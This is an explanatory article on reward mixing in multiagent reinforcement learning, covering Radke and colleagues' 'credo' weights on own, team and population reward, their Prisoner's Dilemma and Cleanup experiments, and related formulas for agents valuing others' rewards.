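# Reward mixing in multiagent reinforcement learning: weighting an agent's own, its team's and the whole population's reward

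## Learning agents, teams and social dilemmas

Reward mixing is a way of training artificial agents in multiagent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment. The designer rewards each agent partly for what happens to others. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) proposed a version that weights the agent's own reward, the average reward of its team and the average reward of the whole population. They called the vector of the three weights the agent's credo. Most of the experiments concern social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not contributing, although all do better if enough contribute.

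### Reinforcement learning, alone and in company

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than from being shown the right action. At each timestep it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and it learns by changing the policy to collect more reward over the long run. It tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) once for every timestep of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 timesteps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The agent can therefore come to prefer an action that brings no immediate reward but leads to states that bring reward later. It has to discover this by trying actions, which can mean giving up reward. Radke (2023) explains in his doctoral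 thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, that an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, while an agent that only experiments collects little reward.

The experiments repeatedly use two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the discounted return of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

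With more than one agent, the standard model is the stochastic game. There are N agents. At each timestep every agent picks an action, the combination of all N actions determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ. Agent i tries to maximise

Vᵢ = Rᵢ,₀ + γRᵢ,₁ + γ²Rᵢ,₂ + …

where the second subscript counts timesteps. Rᵢ is the environment reward: what the environment pays agent i for what happens to it, before any sharing. It can depend on what the other agents do as well as on agent i's own action. Reward mixing replaces Rᵢ in this sum with a blend and leaves the rest of the game alone.

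The agents here are independent learners. Each updates its own policy from its own observations, actions and reward, and treats the others as part of its environment. Other designs let agents share a network, exchange learning updates or consult a central evaluator during training. Independent learning requires none of this, and it lets agents settle into different roles, which Radke wanted to observe. However, the same action in the same state can have a different result later because the other agents have changed their policies, so the convergence guarantees that hold for some single-agent algorithms no longer apply.

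### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The simpler of the two test games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c and c is greater than zero. With b = 5 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, the agent's own payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
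| **Agent cooperates** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns an agent a reward of 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, when each could have had 4 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing its action alone.

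Repeated play can soften the dilemma because a player can answer defection with defection, which makes exploitation less rewarding. The iterated version that Radke and colleagues used makes such retaliation difficult. It has 25 agents in five teams of five. In each episode, every agent meets a randomly drawn counterpart and sees the counterpart's team number but not its identity. The agent does not observe the counterpart's action directly; it learns from its own action and the reward that follows. It therefore cannot retaliate against an individual and can only treat a whole team better or worse. When DQN agents trained only on their own environment reward, with b = 5 and c = 1, they learned almost immediately to defect against everyone.

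### Cleanup

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real dilemmas unfold over time, and that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than of elementary actions. They introduced sequential social dilemmas, which are multi-step games that keep the mixed incentives of the one-move games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave an early full account of one such game, Cleanup, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

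The map is a grid with a river on one side and an apple orchard on the other. Each agent sees only a 15 by 15 cell window around itself. In the version Radke and colleagues used, it has nine actions: five for moving or standing still, two for turning, a beam that cleans the river and a beam that punishes another agent. An agent receives a reward of +1 for eating an apple and none for cleaning. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a successful punishment takes 1 from the punisher's reward and 50 from its target's. Agents rarely punished each other in the team experiments.

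Waste and apples follow two rules. New waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each timestep until it covers 40% of the river, and then stops accumulating. Apples grow only while the covered fraction, w, is below that same 40%. In Radke and colleagues' settings, the chance that an apple appears at a given spot in the orchard in a given timestep is

0.05 × (0.4 − w) / 0.4.

The apple growth rate is thus 5% when the river is clean, 2.5% when it has 20% waste, and zero at the threshold. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives a general form of the rule with a second, lower threshold, below which apples grow at the full rate. Here that lower threshold is zero, so even a little waste slows their growth. In Hughes and colleagues' account, each episode begins with the river saturated with waste, and nobody can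 earn anything until somebody cleans it.

Published descriptions of the waste rule differ, but the river almost certainly gains one unit of waste with probability 0.5 per timestep. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) states this explicitly, and Hughes and colleagues describe waste as appearing in the river with the same probability per timestep. This adds one unit every two timesteps on average, or at most about 500 in an episode of 1,000 timesteps, which a few agents can plausibly clear. Radke and colleagues' appendix instead applies the probability to each clean cell of the river. Under that rule, about half of a clean river would become polluted in one timestep, which is past the threshold, and a small group of cleaners could not keep up.

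The exact settings don't seem to matter much. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tried a waste threshold of 20% and peak growth rates of 2.5%, 10% and 20%, and found no significant change in their results.

### Why self-interested learners fail

Hughes and colleagues gave a test for whether a game with many players is a sequential social dilemma. An agent must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it cooperates while the others exploit it. Agents must also have a reason to defect, either fear or greed. Under fear, an agent earns more by defecting than by being exploited when few others cooperate. Under greed, it earns more by defecting than by joining the cooperators when many others cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since defecting earns 0 rather than −1 against a defector and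 5 rather than 4 against a cooperator. In Cleanup the problem is greed. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of such games built for fast training, measured what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators changed. In their version of Cleanup, apples grew only once at least three agents cleaned the river, and beyond that point an agent earned more by free-riding in the orchard than by cleaning.

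Besides the incentive problem, a learner must also discover that cleaning is useful. This requires credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused the reward that followed. Cleaning brings no immediate reward, and the apples it makes possible appear later, on the other side of the map, where a neighbour may well eat them first. Walking onto an apple, by contrast, earns +1 immediately. Trial and error will therefore reinforce collecting apples long before it reveals the value of cleaning, and an agent that never connects cleaning with apples will not clean even when doing so would serve its own interest.

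Self-interested agents do poorly in every version of Cleanup, but worse in some than in others. When Guo and colleagues trained independent PPO agents on their own rewards, the mean return was 0, compared with 970 when all agents shared one common reward. In Radke and colleagues' earlier experiments with six self-interested agents, one agent typically cleaned while the other five benefited without cleaning, and few apples grew. The difference may arise because Guo and colleagues' version requires three cleaners. An agent that happens to try cleaning alone gains nothing there, whereas it can profit a little if one cleaner is enough to make some apples grow.

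### Teams

Sharing reward changes these incentives. Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma pool their payoffs and split them evenly. If one cooperates and the other defects, the payoffs of −1 and 5 become 2 each. Mutual cooperation still gives 4 each, and mutual defection still gives 0. Each player now earns 2 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma between these two players.

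In reward mixing, a team is a subset of agents that share reward to some degree and are not in zero-sum competition with other teams. Teammates have no common plan or channel of communication, and each learns its own policy. The designer fixes the teams in advance and puts every agent in exactly one. In these experiments, all teams have the same size, n. The team structure is the number of teams and their size. The 25 agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma form five teams of five (n = 5), while Radke and colleagues' six agents in Cleanup form three teams of two (n = 2).

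This arrangement is modelled on multiteam systems, an idea from organisational psychology that Radke traces to 2001 work by Mathieu, Marks and Zaccaro. A multiteam system consists of two or more teams that interact directly and depend on each other in pursuit of a collective goal, as in disaster response or the military. A member may have to balance personal goals against those of the team and of the whole organisation, and the three weights of a credo correspond to these three levels. Studies with human subjects have reached conflicting results on whether coordination within teams or between them matters more, and on whether leadership should be centralised. Radke suggests that artificial agents, with fewer biases of their own, could give more consistent results, although his thesis claims no direct contribution to psychology.

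Early AI research on teamwork used agents that followed rules and did not learn. SharedPlans, which Grosz and Sidner developed from Pollack's model of two agents planning together, described how agents form a joint plan. Tambe's STEAM (1997) let sub-teams carry out parts of a larger task. Radke and colleagues say the early models assumed that teammates have fully common interests. This may be slightly too simple, since by Radke's own account Grosz and Kraus's extension of SharedPlans had agents balance their own success against the group's. The assumption does hold for the best-known learning teams, in games such as capture the flag and robot soccer, where teammates pursue one goal and the two sides are in pure competition. The 2022 teams paper dropped the competition between teams but kept full reward sharing within each team, which the credo paper then relaxed.

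Researchers on social dilemmas had come to treat full sharing, in which every agent trains on the population's average reward, as the best attainable result and the benchmark, partly because earlier studies of Cleanup had reported the highest rewards when agents optimised for everyone's reward. This reasoning is sound for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each act of cooperation adds b − c, here 4, to the total. The population therefore earns the most when everyone always cooperates, and under full sharing no agent has a reason to defect. In Cleanup, too, the joint policy that maximises the average reward by definition earns the population the most, but independent learners may not find it.

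In 2018 Hughes and colleagues warned that simply optimising the group's reward works badly because lazy agents collect the shared reward while contributing little. They also warned that misleading rewards become a worse problem as the number of agents grows. Radke and colleagues later showed that these doubts were justified in Cleanup, where the population earned about a third more under some mixed weightings than under full sharing.

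## The three-part reward and what it weighs

The mixtures that beat full sharing in Cleanup differ from it only in three numbers, which sum to 1. Radke and colleagues train each agent on

credo-based reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average.

The agent's own reward is its environment reward, Rᵢ. The team average is the mean environment reward of the n agents on its team, and the population average is the mean over all N agents. Both averages include the agent itself, so its own reward enters all three terms. The papers call the weights on these terms self-focus (ψ), team-focus (φ) and system-focus (ω).

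When a teammate eats an apple, the agent gets a share of the reward in the same timestep, whatever it was doing. It receives a single number that doesn't show whose rewards went into it. Because this number is a weighted sum, the agent tries to maximise the same weighted sum of discounted returns: ψ times its own, plus φ times its team's average, plus ω times the population's.

In its general form, the model lets an agent belong to several teams, although in the experiments no agent belongs to more than one. Such an agent has a separate φ for each team, and all its weights still sum to 1. The model can also replace the averages with any other function that turns a group's rewards into a reward for each member. Radke mentions two alternatives to instant, equal division: agents that decide for themselves when and how to share, and a central planner that rewards teammates according to their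 contribution to the team's success.

### The triangle of credos

Because the three weights are never negative and sum to 1, every credo is a point in a triangle. The corners are self-interest (1, 0, 0), full sharing within the team (0, 1, 0) and full sharing across the population (0, 0, 1). Radke and colleagues varied the weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 credos. Each cell in the table below shows the population weight, which is 1 minus the self and team weights.

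| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ψ = 0** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **ψ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| **ψ = 0.4** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| **ψ = 0.6** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | | | |
| **ψ = 0.8** | 0.2 | 0 | | | | |
| **ψ = 1** | 0 | | | | | |

On the edge of the triangle where ψ = 0, the agent gives its own reward no more weight than a teammate's. Where φ = 0, team membership doesn't affect how it weights other agents' rewards, and where ω = 0, it gives no weight to other teams' rewards.

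In each experiment, all agents had the same credo and kept it throughout, so every point in the triangle needed its own training runs. Cleanup took eight runs per credo, or 168 in all for a single team structure. Halving the step to 0.1 would have meant 66 credos and 528 runs, so the grid is coarse, and the best mixture may well lie between its points. These experiments don't show, for example, whether a self weight of 0.05 would have done as well as 0.2.

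### Effective weights

The three weights apply to averages, and so they don't directly show how much any one agent's reward counts. To find that out, take a population divided into teams of equal size. The reward of an outsider (an agent on another team) enters the blend only through the population average, which divides it by N. A teammate's reward enters there too, and again through the team average, which divides it by n. The agent's own reward enters through both averages and once more directly. The effective weights are therefore

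- on the agent's own reward: ψ + φ/n + ω/N
- on each teammate's reward: φ/n + ω/N
- on each outsider's reward: ω/N

There are n − 1 teammates and N − n outsiders. The weights on all N agents sum to ψ + φ + ω = 1.

The table below shows the effective weights for the six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two. Its rows are self-interest, full sharing, and the five credos under which the population earned at least 30% more than under full sharing. Radke and colleagues don't report these weights, which are calculated here from the formula.

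| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Own reward | The teammate's | Each of four outsiders' |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), self-interest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1), full sharing | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.033 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

An agent with the credo (0, 1, 0) has a self weight of zero, yet half of its training reward is its own environment reward. The credos of the five successful mixtures differ widely, from ignoring agents outside the team completely to treating them exactly like teammates. But all five put at least a third of the weight on the agent's own reward, which is twice as much as under full sharing.

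The self weight ψ measures how much an agent favours itself over a teammate. Subtracting a teammate's effective weight from the agent's own leaves exactly ψ, whatever the size of the groups. Suppose an agent and its teammate are both close to the same apple. Under (0.2, 0, 0.8), the agent gains 0.333 by eating it and 0.133 by leaving it to the teammate, so getting there first is worth an extra 0.2. Under full sharing, it gains 0.167 either way and has no incentive to eat the apple itself. Subtracting an outsider's effective weight from a teammate's gives φ/n, which measures how much the agent favours a teammate over an outsider.

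Since no weight is negative, an agent's own reward always counts for at least as much as a teammate's, and a teammate's for at least as much as an outsider's. A credo therefore can't describe an agent that puts others before itself or wants them to do badly. Other models are less restrictive. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents in "soft" teams, whose members place random weights on each other's rewards and may value a teammate's reward more than their own. He contrasted these with "hard" teams, which share all rewards equally and correspond to the credo (0, 1, 0).

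### The same credo in groups of different sizes

The same credo gives different effective weights as n and N change. The table below applies the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) to populations of different sizes.

| Agents in the population | Own reward | Each other agent's | All others together | Own weight ÷ weight on one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 2.5 |
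| 25 | 0.232 | 0.032 | 0.768 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.008 | 0.792 | 26 |

As the population grows, the agent gives more weight to the others as a group and less to each one. Which weight matters depends on who benefits from an action. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma helps one other agent, so the relevant weight is the one on a single agent, which shrinks towards zero. Cleaning the river can help everyone who picks apples, so the combined weight on all the others is more relevant.

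This makes it risky to compare the two test games point by point, even though Radke and colleagues present the results of both on the same triangle. With the credo (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), an agent in Cleanup weights its own reward 1.6 times as heavily as a teammate's and 16 times as heavily as an outsider's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 25 agents in teams of five, the ratios are about 2.6 and 41, so the same credo makes agents considerably more self-interested and more partial to their team.

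Game theorists have met the same problem. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, compare several ways of making a player altruistic. One of them, due to Chen and Kempe, is the credo (1 − β, 0, β) in all but name. Another gives a player its own payoff plus a fraction α of everybody's total. The two produce the same incentives when

α = β / (N(1 − β)).

For β = 0.8, α is 0.67 with six players but only 0.16 with 25.

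Effective weights are easier to compare as ratios, because multiplying an agent's whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best for it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses ratios in its experiments because agents typically choose between taking a benefit and letting another agent have it. Each agent keeps a fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The fractions are calculated from a list of ratios, from 20:1 down to 1:1, between the weight on an agent's own reward and the weight on each other agent's reward. For example, seven agents have a ratio of 5:2 when each keeps 29% of its own reward. Six agents with the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) have the same ratio, and each ends up with 33% of its own reward.

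Team structure can also make two of the weights interchangeable. If the whole population is one team, the team average is the population average, so only the sum of φ and ω matters. Likewise, if every team has one member, the team average is the agent's own reward, so only the sum of ψ and φ matters. With the credo fixed at (0, 1, 0), merging one-member teams into a single team therefore moves agents from self-interest to full reward sharing.

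### Moving reward without creating it

When one of the six agents eats an apple under (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), it receives 0.533, its teammate 0.333 and the four outsiders 0.033 each. These add up to 1, the apple's full reward. Mixing preserves the total reward whenever all agents have the same credo, even if the teams differ in size. A team's average, given to every member, adds up to the team's total, and the population's average, given to everyone, adds up to the population's total. The credo-based rewards therefore sum to (ψ + φ + ω) times the sum of all environment rewards, and ψ + φ + ω = 1.

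Economists call this property budget balance. In *D3C*, which presents a method for agents to learn how to mix their rewards, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) say that budget balance rules out taxes, burning payments and "hallucinating rewards". Radke and colleagues criticise earlier schemes in which agents gift reward to each other, on the grounds that the gifts add reward that did not come from the environment.

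Radke and colleagues measured mean population reward in Cleanup from the credo-based rewards. Blending doesn't inflate this measure when all agents have identical credos, because budget balance makes the average credo-based reward equal the average environment reward. A population that earned a third more must therefore have eaten about a third more apples. Blending does affect measured equality, because sharing evens out the rewards used to compute the Gini index.

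Mixing no longer preserves the total reward once agents have different credos. Suppose a population consists of a self-interested agent, (1, 0, 0), and a fully sharing one, (0, 0, 1). If the self-interested agent earns 1, it is credited with 1 and the sharing agent with 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If the sharing agent earns 1, it is credited with 0.5 and the self-interested agent with nothing, for a total of 0.5.

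The reason can be seen in a table with a row for each agent that earns reward and a column for each agent that receives it. To conserve the total, each row must sum to 1, so that every unit earned is distributed exactly once. Gemp and colleagues impose this directly by having each agent control its own row, while the columns can sum to anything. A credo instead makes each column sum to 1, because it sets the weights in the blend that one agent receives. When all credos are the same, any two agents give each other equal weight, so each agent's row matches its column and both sum to 1. Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, changed the formula so that the total is conserved even when agents have different credos.

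### A preference or a transfer

The formula can be read in two ways. The credo could be a preference, meaning that the agent cares about what happens to others and the blend exists only in its training signal. A cleaner would then be rewarded in training when its neighbour eats an apple, but would have no apple itself. The credo could also be a transfer, in which the neighbour hands over part of what it earned and the cleaner is better off by that amount.

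The transfer account can be pictured as two common pots. Each agent keeps a share ψ of its reward, puts φ into its team's pot and ω into the population's. Each pot is divided equally among its contributors, so an agent gets back part of what it put in. With the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) and six agents, an agent keeps 20% of its reward, puts 80% into the population's pot and gets back a sixth of that, about 13% of its reward, which leaves it with 33% in total.

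The credo papers have described credo both as a preference and as a transfer of reward. Radke and colleagues took the name from a dictionary definition, "the beliefs or aims which guide someone's actions", and wrote of how much an agent optimises for each group's goals, which sounds like a preference. But they also described agents as sharing rewards. The later *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) describes credo as the amount of reward an agent keeps or shares with each group, which is a transfer.

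In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, which predates their work on ratios, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) argue that the difference between adding reward and transferring it is important. They object that methods that add rewards to an agent's objective often fail to explain where the extra reward comes from. Such methods rely on the agent's disposition, which a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt, whereas a transfer can be in its interest. In their example, villagers who log a shared forest agree to give each other part of their wood. Each villager then keeps less of what they gain by overcutting and receives part of what the others harvest later if the forest stays healthy. Giving up some wood can leave a villager with more in the end, because it changes what the others do.

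This argument has more requirements. Agents need a way to bind themselves to the agreement, such as a legal contract or a program that carries out the payments. They also need transferable utility, a common currency that every agent values equally. A designer who controls all the agents needs neither, since the designer can write the preference into the training signal.

In the experiments with identical credos, treating the credo as a preference or as a transfer makes no difference to behaviour, because each agent learns from the same reward signal under both accounts. The distinction matters when one agent changes its credo alone. This changes only that agent's objective if the credo is a preference, but it also changes the others' incomes if the credo is a transfer. The choice of account also affects who counts as well off, since a cleaner with no apples is poor if the credo is a preference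 but may be comfortable if it is a transfer.

### Rewards that can be observed, compared and added

Both accounts assume that the rewards being averaged can be observed. Radke criticizes earlier methods based on altruism or on aversion to inequality for needing access to every agent's reward function. A credo also needs every agent's reward if its population weight ω is positive, but only the teammates' rewards if ω = 0. These rewards are readily available in a simulation, but a person's reward can't be observed directly, and Radke and colleagues suggest that teams that include people might have to use performance incentives instead.

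The rewards must also be on the same scale. Radke's model assumes that all agents have identical reward functions, as in Cleanup, where an apple is worth 1 to whoever eats it. Scale hardly matters for an agent trained alone, because multiplying all its rewards by ten leaves its best policy unchanged, but it matters a great deal when rewards are blended. Suppose six agents have the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8), and one agent's rewards are recorded in units ten times smaller, so that its apples count as 10. That change alone would give each of the other agents 1.33 when that agent ate an apple, but only 0.333 for eating one itself.

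Averaging rewards also ignores how they are distributed. The average is the same whether one agent eats six apples or six agents eat one each, so an agent under full sharing has no reason to prefer the even outcome. The model allows any function, so a designer could replace the average with, for example, the reward of the worst-off member. The experiments with fixed credos all use averages, so their findings about credos are limited to populations in which a unit of reward counts the same no matter who receives it.

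## Other formulas for caring about others' reward

A credo blends rewards linearly, so an extra apple for a teammate always adds the same amount to an agent's training reward, however many apples anyone already has. The simplest similar formulas blend two rewards. For example, OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2, used a weight called "team spirit" to balance each agent's own reward against its team's average. Other formulas reward an agent for reaching a particular split of the rewards, or give every pair of agents its own weight. Game theorists have also worked out how much concern for others a given game requires, so we can calculate which credos should produce cooperation.

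### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes the main types. Some people maximise their own success, while others maximise the joint result (prosocial), other people's benefit (altruistic) or their own lead over everyone else (competitive). In interdependence theory, which Kelley and Thibaut set out in 1978, players respond to an "effective matrix", the game's payoffs after each player's preferences have transformed them, rather than to the payoffs in the rules. Reward mixing transforms the rewards of artificial agents in the same way.

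Most versions in the literature are linear, as Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*: one weight on the agent's own reward and another on the reward of others. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, express the two weights with a single angle φ:

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward of the others.

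At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 90° only the others' average reward counts, and at 45° the two count equally. A negative angle describes a competitive agent. A credo with no team weight corresponds to the angle whose tangent is (N − 1)ω / (Nψ + ω). With six agents, full sharing corresponds to 79°, because the five others together count five times as much as the agent itself, and 45° corresponds to the credo (0.4, 0, 0.6). Negative angles and those above 79° lie outside the triangle of credos.

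The best-known use of social value orientation in reinforcement learning is not linear, however. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle and penalised it for missing the target:

training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Mohamed and colleagues cite this work for their linear version, but the two formulas can give opposite incentives. Suppose an agent's target is 45°, and its own reward and the others' average are both 4. The observed angle is then 45°, so there is no penalty. If the others' average rises to 8 while the agent's own reward stays at 4, the observed angle becomes 63° and the agent loses reward, whereas it would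 gain under any linear blend with a positive weight on others.

The angle also doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so doubling everyone's reward leaves it unchanged. An agent that has a target of 90° and earns nothing itself meets its target as soon as the others earn anything, and then has no further reason to help them. A credo that gives weight to others' reward always gives the agent a reason to increase it. But a credo can't specify a preferred split of the rewards, which McKee and colleagues needed to study populations whose members prefer different splits.

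Wei and colleagues combined altruism with a taste for equality in a formula that economists use for goods that partly substitute for each other:

(k × own reward^ρ + (1 − k) × others' reward^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here k is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 the formula is a linear blend, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. With k = 0.5, a split of 4 and 0 is worth as much as a split of 2 and 2 when ρ = 1, but only half as much when ρ = 0.5. The paper gives ρ = 0 as the point where inequality stops mattering, but this doesn't fit the formula. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup, also penalises differences in reward.

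A practical drawback of nonlinear formulas is that their results depend on when rewards arrive. Two agents that eat equally many apples rarely eat them in the same timestep, so their rewards at any one timestep nearly always look unequal. McKee and colleagues therefore smoothed rewards over time, and Wei and colleagues applied their formula to whole returns. A linear blend needs neither adjustment, because blending rewards at each timestep gives the same total as blending whole returns.

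### Prosocial agents in the stag hunt

Concern for others can help even where nobody is tempted to free-ride. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which pays well only if both do it, and foraging, which is safe. With illustrative payoffs:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Agent forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage. Hunting together is better for both, but independent learners often settle on foraging because it is safe, and a little doubt that the partner will hunt is enough to make it look better. When one agent forages, its partner has more reason to doubt that it will hunt.

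Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on

(1 − a) × own reward + a × partner's reward.

For two agents, this is a credo with no team weight and ω = 2a, so a = 0.5 is full sharing. Larger values give the partner's reward more weight than the agent's own, which a credo can't do. With the payoffs above, a self-interested agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. At a = 0.5 this threshold drops to 37.5%, because an agent that forages now counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone.

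Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's a enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both agents end up hunting. They also proved that if one agent is prosocial enough, learning that starts from intermediate beliefs can converge only to hunting. In their matrix experiments, foraging always gave a reward of 1, as in the table, so this guarantee requires a = 1, which means the agent ignores its own reward. They used a = 0.5, which made joint hunting more likely but not certain. Pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two.

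With five players, the results depended on who played whom. When one central agent played with four others who didn't play each other, making only the central agent prosocial greatly improved the odds of joint hunting. When everyone played everyone, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a third game, players chose how much effort to put in, and the lowest effort determined the project's success. Coordination stayed poor in that game even when all five were prosocial, because an agent that works harder alone doesn't raise the minimum, so its extra effort reduces its own reward and benefits nobody.

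Prosociality also helped in grid games and in a cooperative version of the video game Pong, but not equally. Making one agent prosocial helped in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, where agents behaving randomly often discovered that waiting brought more reward. Making one agent prosocial made little difference in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chased the nearest agent and agents learned from early accidents to keep away. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a lone prosocial agent can be exploited in a social dilemma. They also note that when an agent barely affects the others' rewards, including those rewards in its own mostly adds noise and can slow learning.

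### Weights on a network

A credo gives all teammates the same weight and all outsiders the same weight. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) lets the designer set each weight separately. The designer draws a network in which the weight on each arrow is how much one agent "cares about" another, and an arrow from an agent to itself represents concern for its own reward. An extra step between the environment and the learning algorithm uses these weights to turn the individual rewards into shared ones. Six agents need 36 weights, which can all be derived from three numbers and a list of teams under a credo. The network can describe one-sided relationships, such as a leader whom everyone supports and who supports nobody.

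Haeri and colleagues tried six networks of three agents each and found that different networks led to different behaviour. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, point out that these tests used only cooperative tasks. Their own agents played Cleanup and Harvest, a game in which agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. Each agent received its own reward plus a weighted sum of the rewards of three kinds of neighbour:

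- agents directly linked to it
- linked agents with whom it shares a third contact, so that all three know each other
- linked agents on the shortest path to the best-connected agent, meaning the one that lies on the most shortest paths between others

Which neighbours agents valued affected how often they attacked each other in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. Agents in different network positions still changed their behaviour in similar ways. The study was designed to detect differences in behaviour, not to resolve the dilemmas, so it doesn't show which pattern of concern earns a population the most reward.

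This formula adds rewards where a credo averages them, so it credits agents with more reward in total than they earned. If four agents are each linked only to a central agent, and only linked agents get a weight of 1, an apple eaten by the central agent adds 5 to the total credited reward, but an apple eaten by one of the others adds only 2. Training therefore treats the central agent's apples as more valuable. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this by having each agent divide its own reward between itself and its neighbours in proportions that sum to 1. It limits sharing to neighbours because their actions directly affect the reward.

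### How much concern is enough

For simple games, the weight that makes cooperation worthwhile can be calculated. Apt and Schäfer consider a game in which each player receives its own payoff plus α times the sum of all players' payoffs. They define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible sum is also a Nash equilibrium.

A credo without a team weight produces the same incentives when

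α = ω / (Nψ), or equivalently ω = αN / (1 + αN).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains 1, while the total falls by 4. Apt and Schäfer show that α must be at least the ratio of the gain to the loss, which here is 0.25. The population weight that this requires depends on the number of agents and on how many of them benefit from each act of cooperation:

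| Game | α | Population weight ω | Effective weight on own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 25 agents, cooperation helps one other | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 25 agents, cooperation helps all 24 others | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The second row matches Radke and colleagues' version of the game, since their agents meet in pairs. The third row uses the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Apt and Schäfer analyse, in which a cooperator loses c once and every other player gains b. Moving from 2 to 25 agents makes cooperation much harder to sustain if each cooperative act helps one other agent, but lowers the population weight needed for cooperation if each act helps all the others.

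Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, in which users deplete a shared resource. In these games, no credo with a positive self weight can make the best outcome stable, because agents can vary their choices continuously. When the group's total reward is at its peak, an agent that takes slightly more gains roughly what it takes, while the total hardly changes, so the ratio of its gain to the group's loss has no upper limit.

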